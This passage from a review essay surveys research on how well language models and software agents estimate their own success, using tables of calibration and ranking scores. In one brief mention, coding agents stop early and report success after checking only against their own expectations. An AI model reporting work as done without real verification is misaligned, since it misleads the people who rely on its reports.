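Eleven of the 18 models underestimated themselves on average. This is partly because the questions were easy, and a model that gets 93% right can't overestimate itself by more than 7 points. But that limit doesn't explain why a model would underestimate itself by 23 or 68 points.

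DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the most striking case. It estimated its accuracy at roughly 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options, yet its confidence in individual answers averaged at least 88%. These figures are hard to reconcile as one consistent self-assessment. The combination does not fit Crosson and colleagues' pyramid either.

Llama-3-8B looks like the reverse case. Its general claims were almost exactly right on average, but it gave practically all its wrong answers with a confidence above 70%. Together the two models would make a double dissociation if the evidence for both were solid. The evidence for Llama is weak because its claims about separate subjects were no more accurate than answering 50% for every subject, so it probably got the average right by luck. DeepSeek's low ECE is also limited as evidence, because a model that is right 93% of the time gets a low ECE just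 by always being confident.

A model's general claims about its ability can also change a lot from one version to the next, even when the ability barely changes. GLM-5 got 96% of its answers right and underestimated its accuracy by 3 percentage points. Its successor, GLM-5.1, got 94% right and underestimated its accuracy by 37 points.

Models' claims about separate subjects were not much use for prediction either. In a further test, Yin and colleagues used these claims to predict results on new questions in each subject, and the claims beat a single overall accuracy figure in only one of six set-ups. Blandfort and Pawar similarly found that other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. The most striking error in *LADDER* came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which estimated that it would get 80% of a set of word-sorting problems right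 and scored zero. The set had only 15 problems, and the scorer looked for an exact string of text, so the format of the answers may partly explain the score.

It is not clear that newer models avoid the problem. In its system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Opus 5 also made slightly more false factual claims than Opus 4.8, although it was more accurate overall. These failures concern how the model reports confidence in an answer, so they do not necessarily mean that it would predict its own success badly.

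The most recent evidence on general claims is *LLMs don't know who they are* (Variengien, 2026), a set of quick experiments from December 2026. Recent models underestimated their capabilities, and Claude Fable 5.2 gave itself about the same score on a general index of AI capability as Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from a smaller and cheaper line. Unless a prompt told them, the models knew their family but not their version or size. Variengien then gave them web access and the means to write code so that they could test themselves, but they barely changed their estimates. When they did, it was mostly because they had inferred from how recent their training data was that they must be a newer model.

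Variengien suggests that models form their picture of themselves mainly from what people have written about earlier AI systems, and hardly at all from their own performance in training. That would explain why strong recent models underestimate their abilities. It would also resemble the "petrified self" of Alzheimer's disease, except that the outdated picture would be of other models rather than a former self. The explanation works less well for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because a model that based its self-image on reports about its predecessors would be unlikely to conclude that it could do no better than guess.

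## Experiments that repeat the question during and after the task

Researchers have to ask a system about the same tasks before, during and after the work to learn whether predicting success, noticing trouble and grading the result are separate abilities. Two groups did this with agents that repair software, and they disagree about whether confidence rises or falls as the work proceeds.

### One hundred software repairs

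Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempt 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of demanding software repairs that change 107 lines of code on average. Separate agents, built on the same model as the one doing the repair, estimated the chance of success. The agent asked beforehand could read the task and the code. Those asked 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through could also read a record of the work so far. The agent asked afterwards received the task and the finished patch (the proposed change to the code). None of them could run the tests.

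| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repairs that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| At 25% of the work | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| At 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| At 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After, when told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

(The estimates before the work and in the bug search are the success rate plus the reported overconfidence.)

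After the work, the reviewing agents were overconfident by 34 to 55 percentage points. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates of success for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful repairs were below 30%.

Predicting each model's base rate of success for every task would have been more accurate than using the agents' estimates. It would have given Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The agents' best scores, all from the bug search, were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26, respectively.

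### Did seeing the patch help?

The AUROC scores measure how well the same estimates ranked successful repairs above failed ones. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| At 25% of the work | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| At 50% | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
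| At 75% | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| After | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| After, when told to look for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

For all three models, the agent that had seen no attempt ranked the tasks slightly better than the agent that had seen the finished patch. This is surprising because the second agent had all the same information plus the patch.

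The advantage is only suggestive. The intervals for predictions made before and after the task overlap almost completely, and none of the three differences is statistically significant. The agreement between models adds little, since three independent comparisons would all differ in the same direction by chance one time in four, and these weren't independent because all the models attempted the same 100 tasks. Gemini's result is the weakest, with only 22 successes and predictions so close to 100% that they could hardly be ranked. The abstract on the conference website nevertheless presents the advantage Kaddour and colleagues found as fact, without the February paper's caveat about significance.

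If the advantage is real, the patch may have distracted the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The predicting agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the patch depended on the exact name of an internal setting that the agent couldn't look up. The reviewing agent saw a tidy patch with sound logic and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

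Mistakes that affect both writing and review could have the same effect. A model that has learned the wrong name for a setting will use that name in the patch and accept it when reviewing the patch.

The two estimates may contain different information. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of the two for each task, AUROC rose to 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude but stayed at 0.51 for Gemini. The gains for GPT and Claude could mean that the predictor and the reviewer flagged partly different failures, but gains this small could also be due to chance.

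### Doubt that fell on successes and failures alike

Confidence fell during the work in all three models, including on 97% of tasks for Claude and 71% for GPT. The average estimates for successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. If the agents had detected that their repairs were going wrong, their confidence should have fallen more on the tasks they went on to fail. Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern "cold feet".

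Claude was a partial exception, but an unhelpful one, because its estimates fell more on the tasks it solved (46 points) than on the tasks it failed (38 points). The correlation is weak (−0.20, p = 0.04), and with three models tested, one such result could easily occur by chance.

Claude's overconfidence fell from 37 points before the start to 10 points halfway through. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because its average estimate was falling from 64% to 17% and had to pass its success rate of 27% at some point. Its AUROC halfway through was 0.52, so it had almost no ability to tell which repairs would work.

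Claude's average estimate then jumped from 17% three-quarters of the way through the task to 61% for the finished patch, which is just as odd. A single agent would be unlikely to recover so sharply, but these were separate agents with different instructions and material. The agents asked during the work had to consider whether the approach was sound and whether there were signs of confusion, and they read unfinished work that included dead ends, while the reviewer received a clean patch. Some of the fall in confidence may therefore reflect how unfinished work looks, regardless of its eventual result.

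### Asking for bugs

In another version of the final review, Kaddour and colleagues told the agent that its job was to find problems and had it search for them before giving an estimate. Average estimates fell by 12 to 15 points, and expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

Any instruction that lowers an overconfident agent's estimates of success will improve its calibration, even if the agent learns nothing about the patch. To check for this, the researchers compared how far the estimates fell on successful and on failed repairs.

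| | Fall on successes | Fall on failures | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.55 | 0.64 |

GPT's estimates fell by practically the same amount on both, so the bug search only lowered them across the board. An evaluator with a record of past results could do the same with arithmetic. The researchers tried this with Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed success rates. It reduced GPT's calibration error to 0.01, far below what the bug search achieved. (Always answering 35% would reduce it to zero, so the low figure shows how easy this part of the problem is.)

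For Gemini and Claude, the fall was larger on failures than on successes, which suggests that looking for bugs turned up real flaws, but the difference was not significant for either model (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude). In one case, a patch added a missing field to a library catalogue's search. The ordinary reviewer gave it 85%. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later step would still leave the field out of the results and gave it 25%, and the patch failed.

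The bug-hunting agents also averaged 23.4 steps per task, compared with 12.7 for the ordinary reviewers, and cost more than twice as much. The extra reading could explain the better ranking just as plausibly as the instruction to look for bugs. A fairer comparison would tell the ordinary reviewers to take as many steps.

### Asking the agent that does the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work. They used 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, an older and generally easier benchmark, and ten models, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting GPT-5.1 twice, with reasoning on and off. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command. After every call it estimated its chance of eventually succeeding, and after submitting the repair it gave a final estimate. The researchers told the agents they would be judged on the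 accuracy of these estimates, not on their success at the repairs.

All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model, became substantially less so. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

Ranking improved during the work in all the OpenAI models except GPT-5.1 with reasoning. In the Sonnet models, it improved over the early steps and then fell below its starting level. These models' confidence at first rose faster on the tasks they went on to solve than on the ones they failed, which separated successes from failures. But their confidence on the failures kept rising until the separation was gone. Several Sonnet models then ranked their repairs significantly better when asked to reflect on the submitted work. Only four models, all from OpenAI, ranked significantly better in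 their final estimate than in the one after the first tool call.

Constant optimism is a poor explanation for the Sonnet results, because it could not raise average overconfidence or worsen the ranking as evidence came in. The Sonnet models must have used the evidence from their own work badly, perhaps by mistaking activity for progress.

### Why confidence fell in one experiment and rose in the other

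The two experiments differ in almost everything that could matter.

| | Kaddour and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who gives the estimate | A separate agent built on the same model | The agent doing the work |
| How often during the work | Three times | After every tool call, up to 70 times |
| Tasks | 100 harder repairs | 499 generally easier repairs |
| How they measure progress | As a share of each run | By number of tool calls |
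| Average confidence during the work | Fell in all three models | Rose in the Claude Sonnet models, fell substantially only in GPT-4o |

An agent may be more confident in work that appears to be its own. In an experiment described in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave the probability that each of the four options in a multiple-choice question was correct, with each option presented either as the model's own answer or as the user's. The four probabilities should add up to 100%, but they added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers were presented as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they were presented as the user's. An agent doing a task could therefore be more confident than an agent reading the record of that work.

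Kaddour and colleagues' own test of favouritism is less clear, because both judges rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT may have rated its own patches higher simply because they were more convincing.

Frequent questions could also raise confidence. An agent that has already given 20 estimates can see them, and each new question refers to its "progress thus far". Gradually rising estimates would fit a job that is moving towards completion. Task difficulty would work in the same direction, because an agent with a hard repair meets more visible setbacks.

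How the researchers measured progress could by itself create part of the disagreement. When an agent finished early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps. Suppose two agents both report 60% while working and 90% when they finish, one after 10 tool calls and the other after 50. Readings at 25%, 50% and 75% of each run would all be 60%, so confidence would look flat. Averaging the two agents' estimates at each tool call would give 60% at first, 75% from call 10 and 90% at call 50, so confidence would appear to rise steadily, although both agents behaved the same way.

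This could also explain some of the rise and fall in the Sonnet models' ranking. If the agent that finishes early succeeds and the slow one fails, their estimates differ from call 10 to call 49 and are equal before and after. But in this example the ranking only returns to its starting level, while the Sonnet models' ranking ended below where it started.

Neither group varied these features one at a time, so their results can't show which matters most. A useful experiment would question both the working agent and a separate reader at the same points in the same runs.

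### When confidence becomes informative

A newer experiment shows that confidence does not always rise when the agent doing the task reports it. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open-weight models answer difficult questions, mostly by searching the web, and report their confidence at every step. Halfway through, their average confidence was 77% and their success rate was 31%. By the end, their average confidence had fallen to 65%.

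Ranking improved suddenly near the end of the run. The average AUROC was at most 0.60 halfway through, still below 0.70 at 90%, and 0.85 at the end. Compared with its average over the first 70% of the run, final confidence was 15 points higher on successes and 6 points lower on failures. The "cold feet" agents did not show this pattern.

Li and colleagues attribute the late improvement to how often agents change direction. On one set of questions, 87% of the runs contained at least one switch to a new line of search, with an average of 8.5 switches per run. An agent's confidence in a line of search that it later drops is a poor guide to whether its final answer will be right. They also asked one of the models for its confidence in a separate call after each step, and its ranking still improved only towards the end.

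Failure was predictable earlier on command-line tasks. Three of the models reached an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through, and between 0.79 and 0.87 at the end. Li and colleagues think this is because commands leave lasting changes, so an early mistake is harder to recover from. Consistent with this, the agents changed direction less often on these tasks.

These final scores are far better than the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers achieved. The working agents had seen the results of their own searches and commands, while the reviewers had to judge a patch by reading it. The type of failure probably matters too. An agent that has searched for an hour and found nothing can hardly fail to notice, like an Alzheimer's patient who can't think of a word. Failure is harder to notice when an agent has written a plausible patch that fails a hidden test, as it is for a patient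 who gives a wrong answer that feels right.

Coding agents still often mistake a plausible result for a working one. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 69 software projects in which an agent must build on its own earlier code over 5 to 15 steps. When agents failed, they often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

An agent can achieve a high AUROC during a task by recognising that the task is hard, without noticing its own errors. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) separates the two by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, which cancels out the difficulty. After training that improved a small model's estimates during a task, the model could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but was less good at telling a good attempt from a bad one. The length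 of a run can also indicate its result. In three sets of recorded runs, the step number and the amount of text the agent wrote predicted success with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, without using its stated confidence.

Kaddour et al. and Barkan et al. used one attempt per task, so their scores reflect both the difficulty of the task and how well the attempt was going. Changes in AUROC during a run are therefore more informative than its level, because the task stays the same.

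### People and chatbots on the same quizzes

None of these experiments on agents included people. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks and asked both beforehand how many items they would get right and afterwards how many they had got right. One task was to guess what 20 quick sketches showed, another was a quiz of 22 obscure trivia questions, and the last was 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as which sports team had better grades. Everyone first did a short practice round with the correct answers provided, but received no feedback in the main round.

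The table shows the average size of the error in these totals, regardless of direction, before and after the task.

| | Sketches (20) | Trivia (22) | University quiz (30) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 2.95 → 2.36 | 3.51 → 3.72 | 4.84 → 4.28 |
| ChatGPT | 1.47 → 3.67 | 3.39 → 3.42 | 6.39 → 6.62 |
| Gemini | 9.10 → 13.47 | 4.94 → 6.65 | 1.57 → 3.58 |
| Claude Sonnet | not tested | 2.15 → 1.44 | 1.08 → 1.50 |
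| Claude Haiku | not tested | 2.50 → 2.07 | 3.98 → 3.64 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash gave the most extreme result. It recognised 0.93 of the 20 sketches on average, but it predicted 10.03 before the attempt and estimated 14.40 afterwards. Its second estimate was more than 4 sketches further from its actual score than its first. ChatGPT recognised 12.50 sketches, about as many as people did, but its estimate also became less accurate, rising from 13.23 before the attempt to 16.07 afterwards.

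Claude Haiku's estimates became significantly more accurate after both quizzes it took. Claude Sonnet's did after the trivia quiz but became less accurate after the university quiz. Bittel therefore goes too far in writing, in Carnegie Mellon University's news story about the research, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. People's estimates improved significantly only with the sketches. After the trivia quiz, people estimated that they had answered an average of 9.69 questions correctly, fewer than the 11 expected from guessing between two options. Their actual average was 11.52.

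Cash and colleagues suggest that people improve because they can feel how hard it was to come up with an answer, and that chatbots have no such experience. They acknowledge that Haiku's improvement is difficult to explain this way. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

Gemini's confidence in its guesses about single sketches was much more accurate than its estimates of its total score. Across 600 guesses, its confidence tended to be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.74, close to the 0.79 that people achieved. This is roughly the reverse of the Alzheimer's patients who predicted their total score well but could not tell which answers were right. The 0.74 is imprecise because only about 28 guesses were correct, but even the bottom of its interval (0.62 to 0.85) is above the 0.5 expected from chance.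 Either measure alone would give a misleading picture of how well Gemini could judge its own performance.

### Two models that change places

Other experiments on short questions mostly find that models' estimates improve after they answer, unlike the reviewers' estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (Kale, 2026) compared seven models' estimates before and after they answered factual, mathematical and logical questions. The improvements were usually modest. The largest was in mathematics, where the average AUROC of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.61 to 0.77.

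*Beyond Calibration* (Kale, 2026) gives separate results for these two models, including on 500 mathematical problems and 400 logic puzzles. Each model first estimated its chance of success without solving the problem. It then tried to solve the problem in response to a separate prompt. Finally, it saw its own answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

| | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
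| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

On the logic puzzles, Claude was better calibrated before answering and GPT was better calibrated afterwards. The 95% intervals for the two models don't overlap at either point. Both estimates are about the same answers, so a change in difficulty or ability can't explain the reversal. If each model had a fixed level of optimism, the one that was worse calibrated before answering should normally be worse afterwards too.

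In the head-injury study, patients who predicted their scores well also tended to catch their errors. The logic puzzles show that calibration at one point does not guarantee calibration at another, at least in these two models. The models ranked their finished answers about equally well, so the puzzles don't provide a double dissociation in ranking.

Whether Claude's ranking was better before or after answering depended on the subject. In mathematics, it could not tell beforehand which problems it would solve, but it judged its finished answers well. On the logic puzzles, its ranking was slightly better before it answered, though the intervals overlap. This may be because a model can check the steps in a finished calculation, while a wrong solution to a puzzle can read as smoothly as a right one.

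## Experiments that give AI systems feedback on their failures

Researchers can give an AI system feedback on its failures by putting the results of earlier tasks in its context, the text a model reads before it responds, or by training the model on those results, which changes its weights. Changes to the weights last, but feedback in the context is gone once the session ends, much as the corrected estimates of the Alzheimer's patients in Stewart and colleagues' study faded within an hour.

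Either kind of feedback could teach a system how often it succeeds overall, which tasks it is likely to fail, or both. In most of the experiments so far, systems learned much more about their overall success rate.

### Nine contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues told Llama, GPT and Claude models to act as software contractors and maximise their profit. Each session offered nine contracts in sequence, each for one Python task. For each contract, the model estimated its probability of success and decided whether to accept. If it accepted, it wrote the code, earning $1 if the code passed every test and losing $1 if it didn't. The researchers then told it the result and its total profit, and this history stayed in the context for the rest of the session. A model that declined got no feedback on whether it would have succeeded.

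If the chance of success is p, accepting earns p × 1 − (1 − p) × 1 = 2p − 1 dollars on average, and declining earns nothing. To maximize average profit, a model should accept whenever p is above 0.5.

The researchers used only tasks that either every model or no model could solve, and ran all 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks. Each contract therefore had a 50% chance of being solvable, regardless of the earlier ones. A model could learn its average success rate from past results, but it had to read the next task to judge whether it could solve it.

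GPT-4.1's average estimate and acceptance rate stayed high over the nine contracts, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. Its average estimate fell much less than its acceptance rate. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

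The profitable models' AUROC improved only slightly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not improve at all. They earned more because they declined more contracts, not because they got much better at telling which ones they could do. For example, a model that accepts everything earns nothing on average, however well its estimates rank the tasks. If it starts accepting 65% of the solvable tasks and 35% of the unsolvable ones, it accepts half the contracts and earns (0.65 − 0.35) / 2 = $0.15 per contract offered. It could make this change without getting any better at ranking the tasks.

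All the models' average estimates stayed above 50%. Barkan and colleagues find this notable because the models had failed half the time in their own experience. That failure rate is only roughly right for a model that chooses well, because it gets results only for the contracts it accepts. In the example above, 65% of the accepted contracts succeed, which is higher than the true rate of 50%.

### Is it risk aversion?

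Barkan and colleagues attribute the large fall in acceptance to risk aversion. A risk-averse model will bet a dollar to win a dollar only if it estimates its chance of success at more than 50%. Suppose its threshold is 80% and most of its estimates are around 85%. If every estimate falls by only ten points, the model will decline nearly everything.

To measure risk aversion, the researchers grouped the contracts by how much profit the model had made so far and looked for the threshold that best separated acceptances from refusals. One threshold per group predicted nearly all the decisions. A model at its threshold t should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so with no profit so far,

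t × u(1) + (1 − t) × u(−1) = u(0),

where u is the value the model places on each level of profit. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −t / (1 − t). With a threshold of 80%, losing a dollar counts four times as much as winning one. Every model came out risk averse at every level of profit, though most were less so after losing more than $2.

This calculation assumes that models act on the probabilities they state. But a model that says 80% for tasks it completes half the time might partly correct for its overconfidence when deciding. It would then decline contracts at a stated 80% without being risk averse, and the calculation would still make it look risk averse. The instructions also told models to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which could raise the threshold by itself. Offering the same models bets on coin tosses with known odds would help to separate these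 explanations, because there would be no overconfidence to correct for.

### Penalties without results

Announcing a penalty seems to have much less effect than Barkan and colleagues' contracts did. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p) × λ, which is positive when p is above λ / (1 + λ). That threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1, 0.91 when λ is 10, and 0.99 when λ is 100.

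The models almost never declined, even at the highest penalties, and telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding made practically no difference. This looks like the opposite of risk aversion. But these models weren't told their results between questions, and the questions came from exams, so the two experiments don't show whether feedback makes models more cautious.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also applied the rule outside the models, using each model's stated confidence to decide whether its answer should count. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised all ten models' average scores at penalties of 10 or more. Gemini 3 Flash's score, for instance, rose from −0.52 to −0.17 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. The researchers conclude that models often have information about when they might be wrong but fail to act on it. However,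 all ten scores were still below zero, which is what a program would score by declining every question. Even a perfect decision rule could not make good use of the models' stated confidence because it was too high.

### Giving a model its past scores

A record of past results can also help with new kinds of question, though not by much. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (*REHEARSE*, 2025) had four models answer 50 questions about common misconceptions and state their confidence each time. The scoring rule penalised confident mistakes heavily. At 99% confidence, a right answer earned 60 points and a wrong one lost 187. They then put each model's scored record in its context, with a label such as "overconfident", and asked it academic questions, trivia and school maths problems.

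The full method also included an instruction for the model to reason step by step. The table gives averages over the four models and three sets of questions.

| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 64% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Record only | 63% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 78% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| Both | 77% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Fang and colleagues report that the full method cuts ECE by 58%. Reasoning alone accounts for about four-fifths of that reduction, largely because the models got more answers right and so were less overconfident. The record lowered ECE by 0.03 to 0.04 both with and without reasoning. It raised AUROC slightly without reasoning and lowered it slightly with reasoning, so it mostly changed the models' overall level of confidence.

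In tests on two of the models, a record of ten questions often worked as well as one of 50, and with 100 questions one model's calibration on academic questions got worse. A model may need only a few results to detect its overconfidence, and more results of the same kind may add little to its prediction for the next question.

Some agents keep written notes after a session ends, and these notes fall between the two kinds of feedback. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts one to three short lessons from each past task and adds them to the context of later ones. With all 191 lessons, DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 9.5 percentage points more tasks on a benchmark of everyday app use. The benefit varied by model, and one lesson that was well supported by past runs backfired. These results measure success, though, and an agent could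 use such notes to get better at its tasks without getting better at predicting how they will go.

### Training confidence on the final outcome

Hathidara used the feedback to update model weights. The main experiment used a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, trained on household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation where an agent might have to find a mug, clean it and put it on a shelf.

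1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At every step it outputs an action and a number from 0 to 100 for the chance that this attempt will eventually succeed.
2. Each attempt ends in success (Y = 1) or failure (Y = 0). Every step in the attempt gets that label, even if the step itself was sensible.
3. Each stated confidence c earns a Brier reward of 1 − (c − Y)². In a failed attempt, a confidence of 0.7 earns 0.51 and a confidence of 0.2 earns 0.96.
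4. The training program compares each reward with the average for the six attempts, adds a similar comparison for whether the attempt succeeded, and adjusts the weights to make better-than-average responses more likely.

Hathidara used the final outcome because long tasks usually have many valid solutions, which makes it hard to say whether any single step was correct.

The Brier reward encourages honest estimates. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward is

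p × [1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p) × [1 − c²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

The agent's stated confidence affects only the last term, which is zero when c = p and negative otherwise. If an attempt has a 30% chance of success, the agent earns 0.79 on average by stating 30%, 0.70 by stating 0%, and 0.43 by stating 90%.

Hathidara never trained the live agent on this reward alone. Two of the four versions added a small bonus for confidence near 50%, to stop the estimates from collapsing to 0 or 100%. The other two added a bonus for estimates that differed from the group's average. When the first bonus is added to the plain Brier reward, the estimate that maximizes the total is (p + 0.2) / 1.4 instead of p, where p is the chance of success. At the average success rate per step of about 5%, that is 18%. The agent trained this way averaged 16% confidence, so the bonus can roughly account for most of its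 remaining overconfidence.

Hathidara also compared six forms of the reward, this time on recorded runs of an agent shopping on a simulated website. All six gave an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.88, compared with 0.56 for training without a confidence reward. One of them, 1 − |c − Y|, does not encourage honest estimates, because its expected value is highest at 100% whenever p is above 0.5 and at 0% whenever p is below 0.5. It still reached 0.84, but AUROC does not measure calibration, which this reward could damage.

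Fang and colleagues did check calibration when they tried a scoring rule with the same flaw, though they describe it as proper. Expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.011 worse. Their models probably responded to being told they had been overconfident rather than calculating which report would score best.

### How much of the improvement is the base rate?

Training on the household tasks lowered ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version. A control version, trained the same way but without a reward for accurate confidence, had an ECE of 0.43. Training for accurate confidence barely changed the agents' success rate, which was 20% before training and 19% to 20% after.

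Much of the improvement came from learning the base rate, as Hathidara acknowledges. Average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. Only about 5% of steps belonged to successful attempts, because failed attempts ran longer. Always predicting this rate would give a Brier score between 0.044 and 0.054. The trained agents' scores fell in the same range, so over all steps they did about as well as a constant prediction.

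The trained agents' estimates were more useful in the first three steps. Their Brier scores there were 0.137 to 0.157, while a constant prediction would score about 0.15 to 0.16.

Fitting a curve to past results, as Kaddour and colleagues did, achieves the part of the improvement that comes from learning the base rate, without any training. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), this method greatly lowered the Brier score on one coding benchmark, but the best results were only 1% to 2% better than always predicting the pass rate.

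### Four ways to compare successes and failures

Hathidara uses four AUROC scores to separate the effects of task difficulty, attempt quality and progress through the attempt. The scores differ only in which steps they compare.

| AUROC | What it compares | What can raise it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled | Any step of a successful attempt with any step of a failed one | Task difficulty, the quality of the attempt, and depth (the step number) |
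| Between tasks | The same steps, after replacing each confidence with the task's average | Task difficulty |
| Within a task | Successful and failed attempts at the same task | The quality of the attempt and depth |
| Within a task, at equal depth | The same, but only at the same step number | The quality of the attempt |

Suppose an agent attempts an easy task six times and succeeds five times, then attempts a hard task six times and succeeds once. It estimates its chance of success at 80% throughout the easy task and 20% throughout the hard one. Taking one estimate per attempt, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of a success and a failure. The success has the higher estimate in 25 pairs, the lower estimate in one, and the same estimate in ten. Ties count as half, so the AUROC pooled across both tasks is (25 + 5) / 36 = 0.83. The AUROC within each task is only 0.5, because the agent gives the same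 estimate whether an attempt is going well or badly.

The step number can be just as misleading. Failed attempts at household tasks last longer, so late steps mostly belong to failures. A rule based only on step number, which rated earlier steps as more likely to lead to success, had a pooled AUROC of 0.82 on the untrained agent's attempts, compared with 0.74 for the agent's own confidence. In the first three steps alone, the rule was no better than chance.

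The table below gives the results for 128 new household tasks.

| AUROC | Steps | Untrained | Control | Four trained versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled | First three | 0.689 | 0.708 | 0.737–0.790 |
| Pooled | First only | 0.562 | 0.568 | 0.642–0.700 |
| Between tasks | First three | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848–0.897 |
| Within a task | First three | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585–0.661 |
| Within a task, at equal depth | All | 0.633 | 0.646 | 0.607–0.685 |

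Both the trained agents and the untrained agent were much better at ranking tasks than at ranking attempts. The clearest change with training was that the agents could rank tasks from the first step. In a small test of 64 tasks, Hathidara set the untrained agent to always choose its most likely output, and it gave exactly 50% at the first step on every task. It began to distinguish between the tasks only after its first action produced a result.

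With earlier recognition, the share of the most confident 10% of early steps that came from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But the training would not have helped a user choose which tasks to keep. Keeping only the half with the highest average confidence over the first three steps would have given a success rate of about 35% to 36% with or without it.

Training did not detectably improve the household agents' ability to spot a failing attempt. On tasks where both the untrained and the trained agent had some successes and some failures, the score within a task fell by 0.03 to 0.09 in all four versions. None of these changes was significant, and each version had only 7 to 13 such tasks, so a modest improvement is still possible. Changes at equal depth ranged from −0.03 to +0.05.

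This is partly due to what the agent learns from. At the first step, all six attempts look the same, so the most accurate estimate is the task's success rate. If all six fail, every step lowers confidence in that task, and the agent has no successful attempt to compare with the failures. Hathidara concludes that better detection of failing attempts requires training signals that contrast attempts at the same task.

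TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, is a possible exception. On tasks that both agents sometimes completed and sometimes failed, training raised the score within a task by a statistically significant 0.27 at the first step and 0.07 over the first three. But across all tasks with mixed results, the trained agent scored 0.51 over the first three steps, up from 0.48, which is close to guessing. Hathidara could not tell whether the improvement came from the reward for confidence or from the agent stating its confidence in the right format more often.

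### Why low confidence is hard to train

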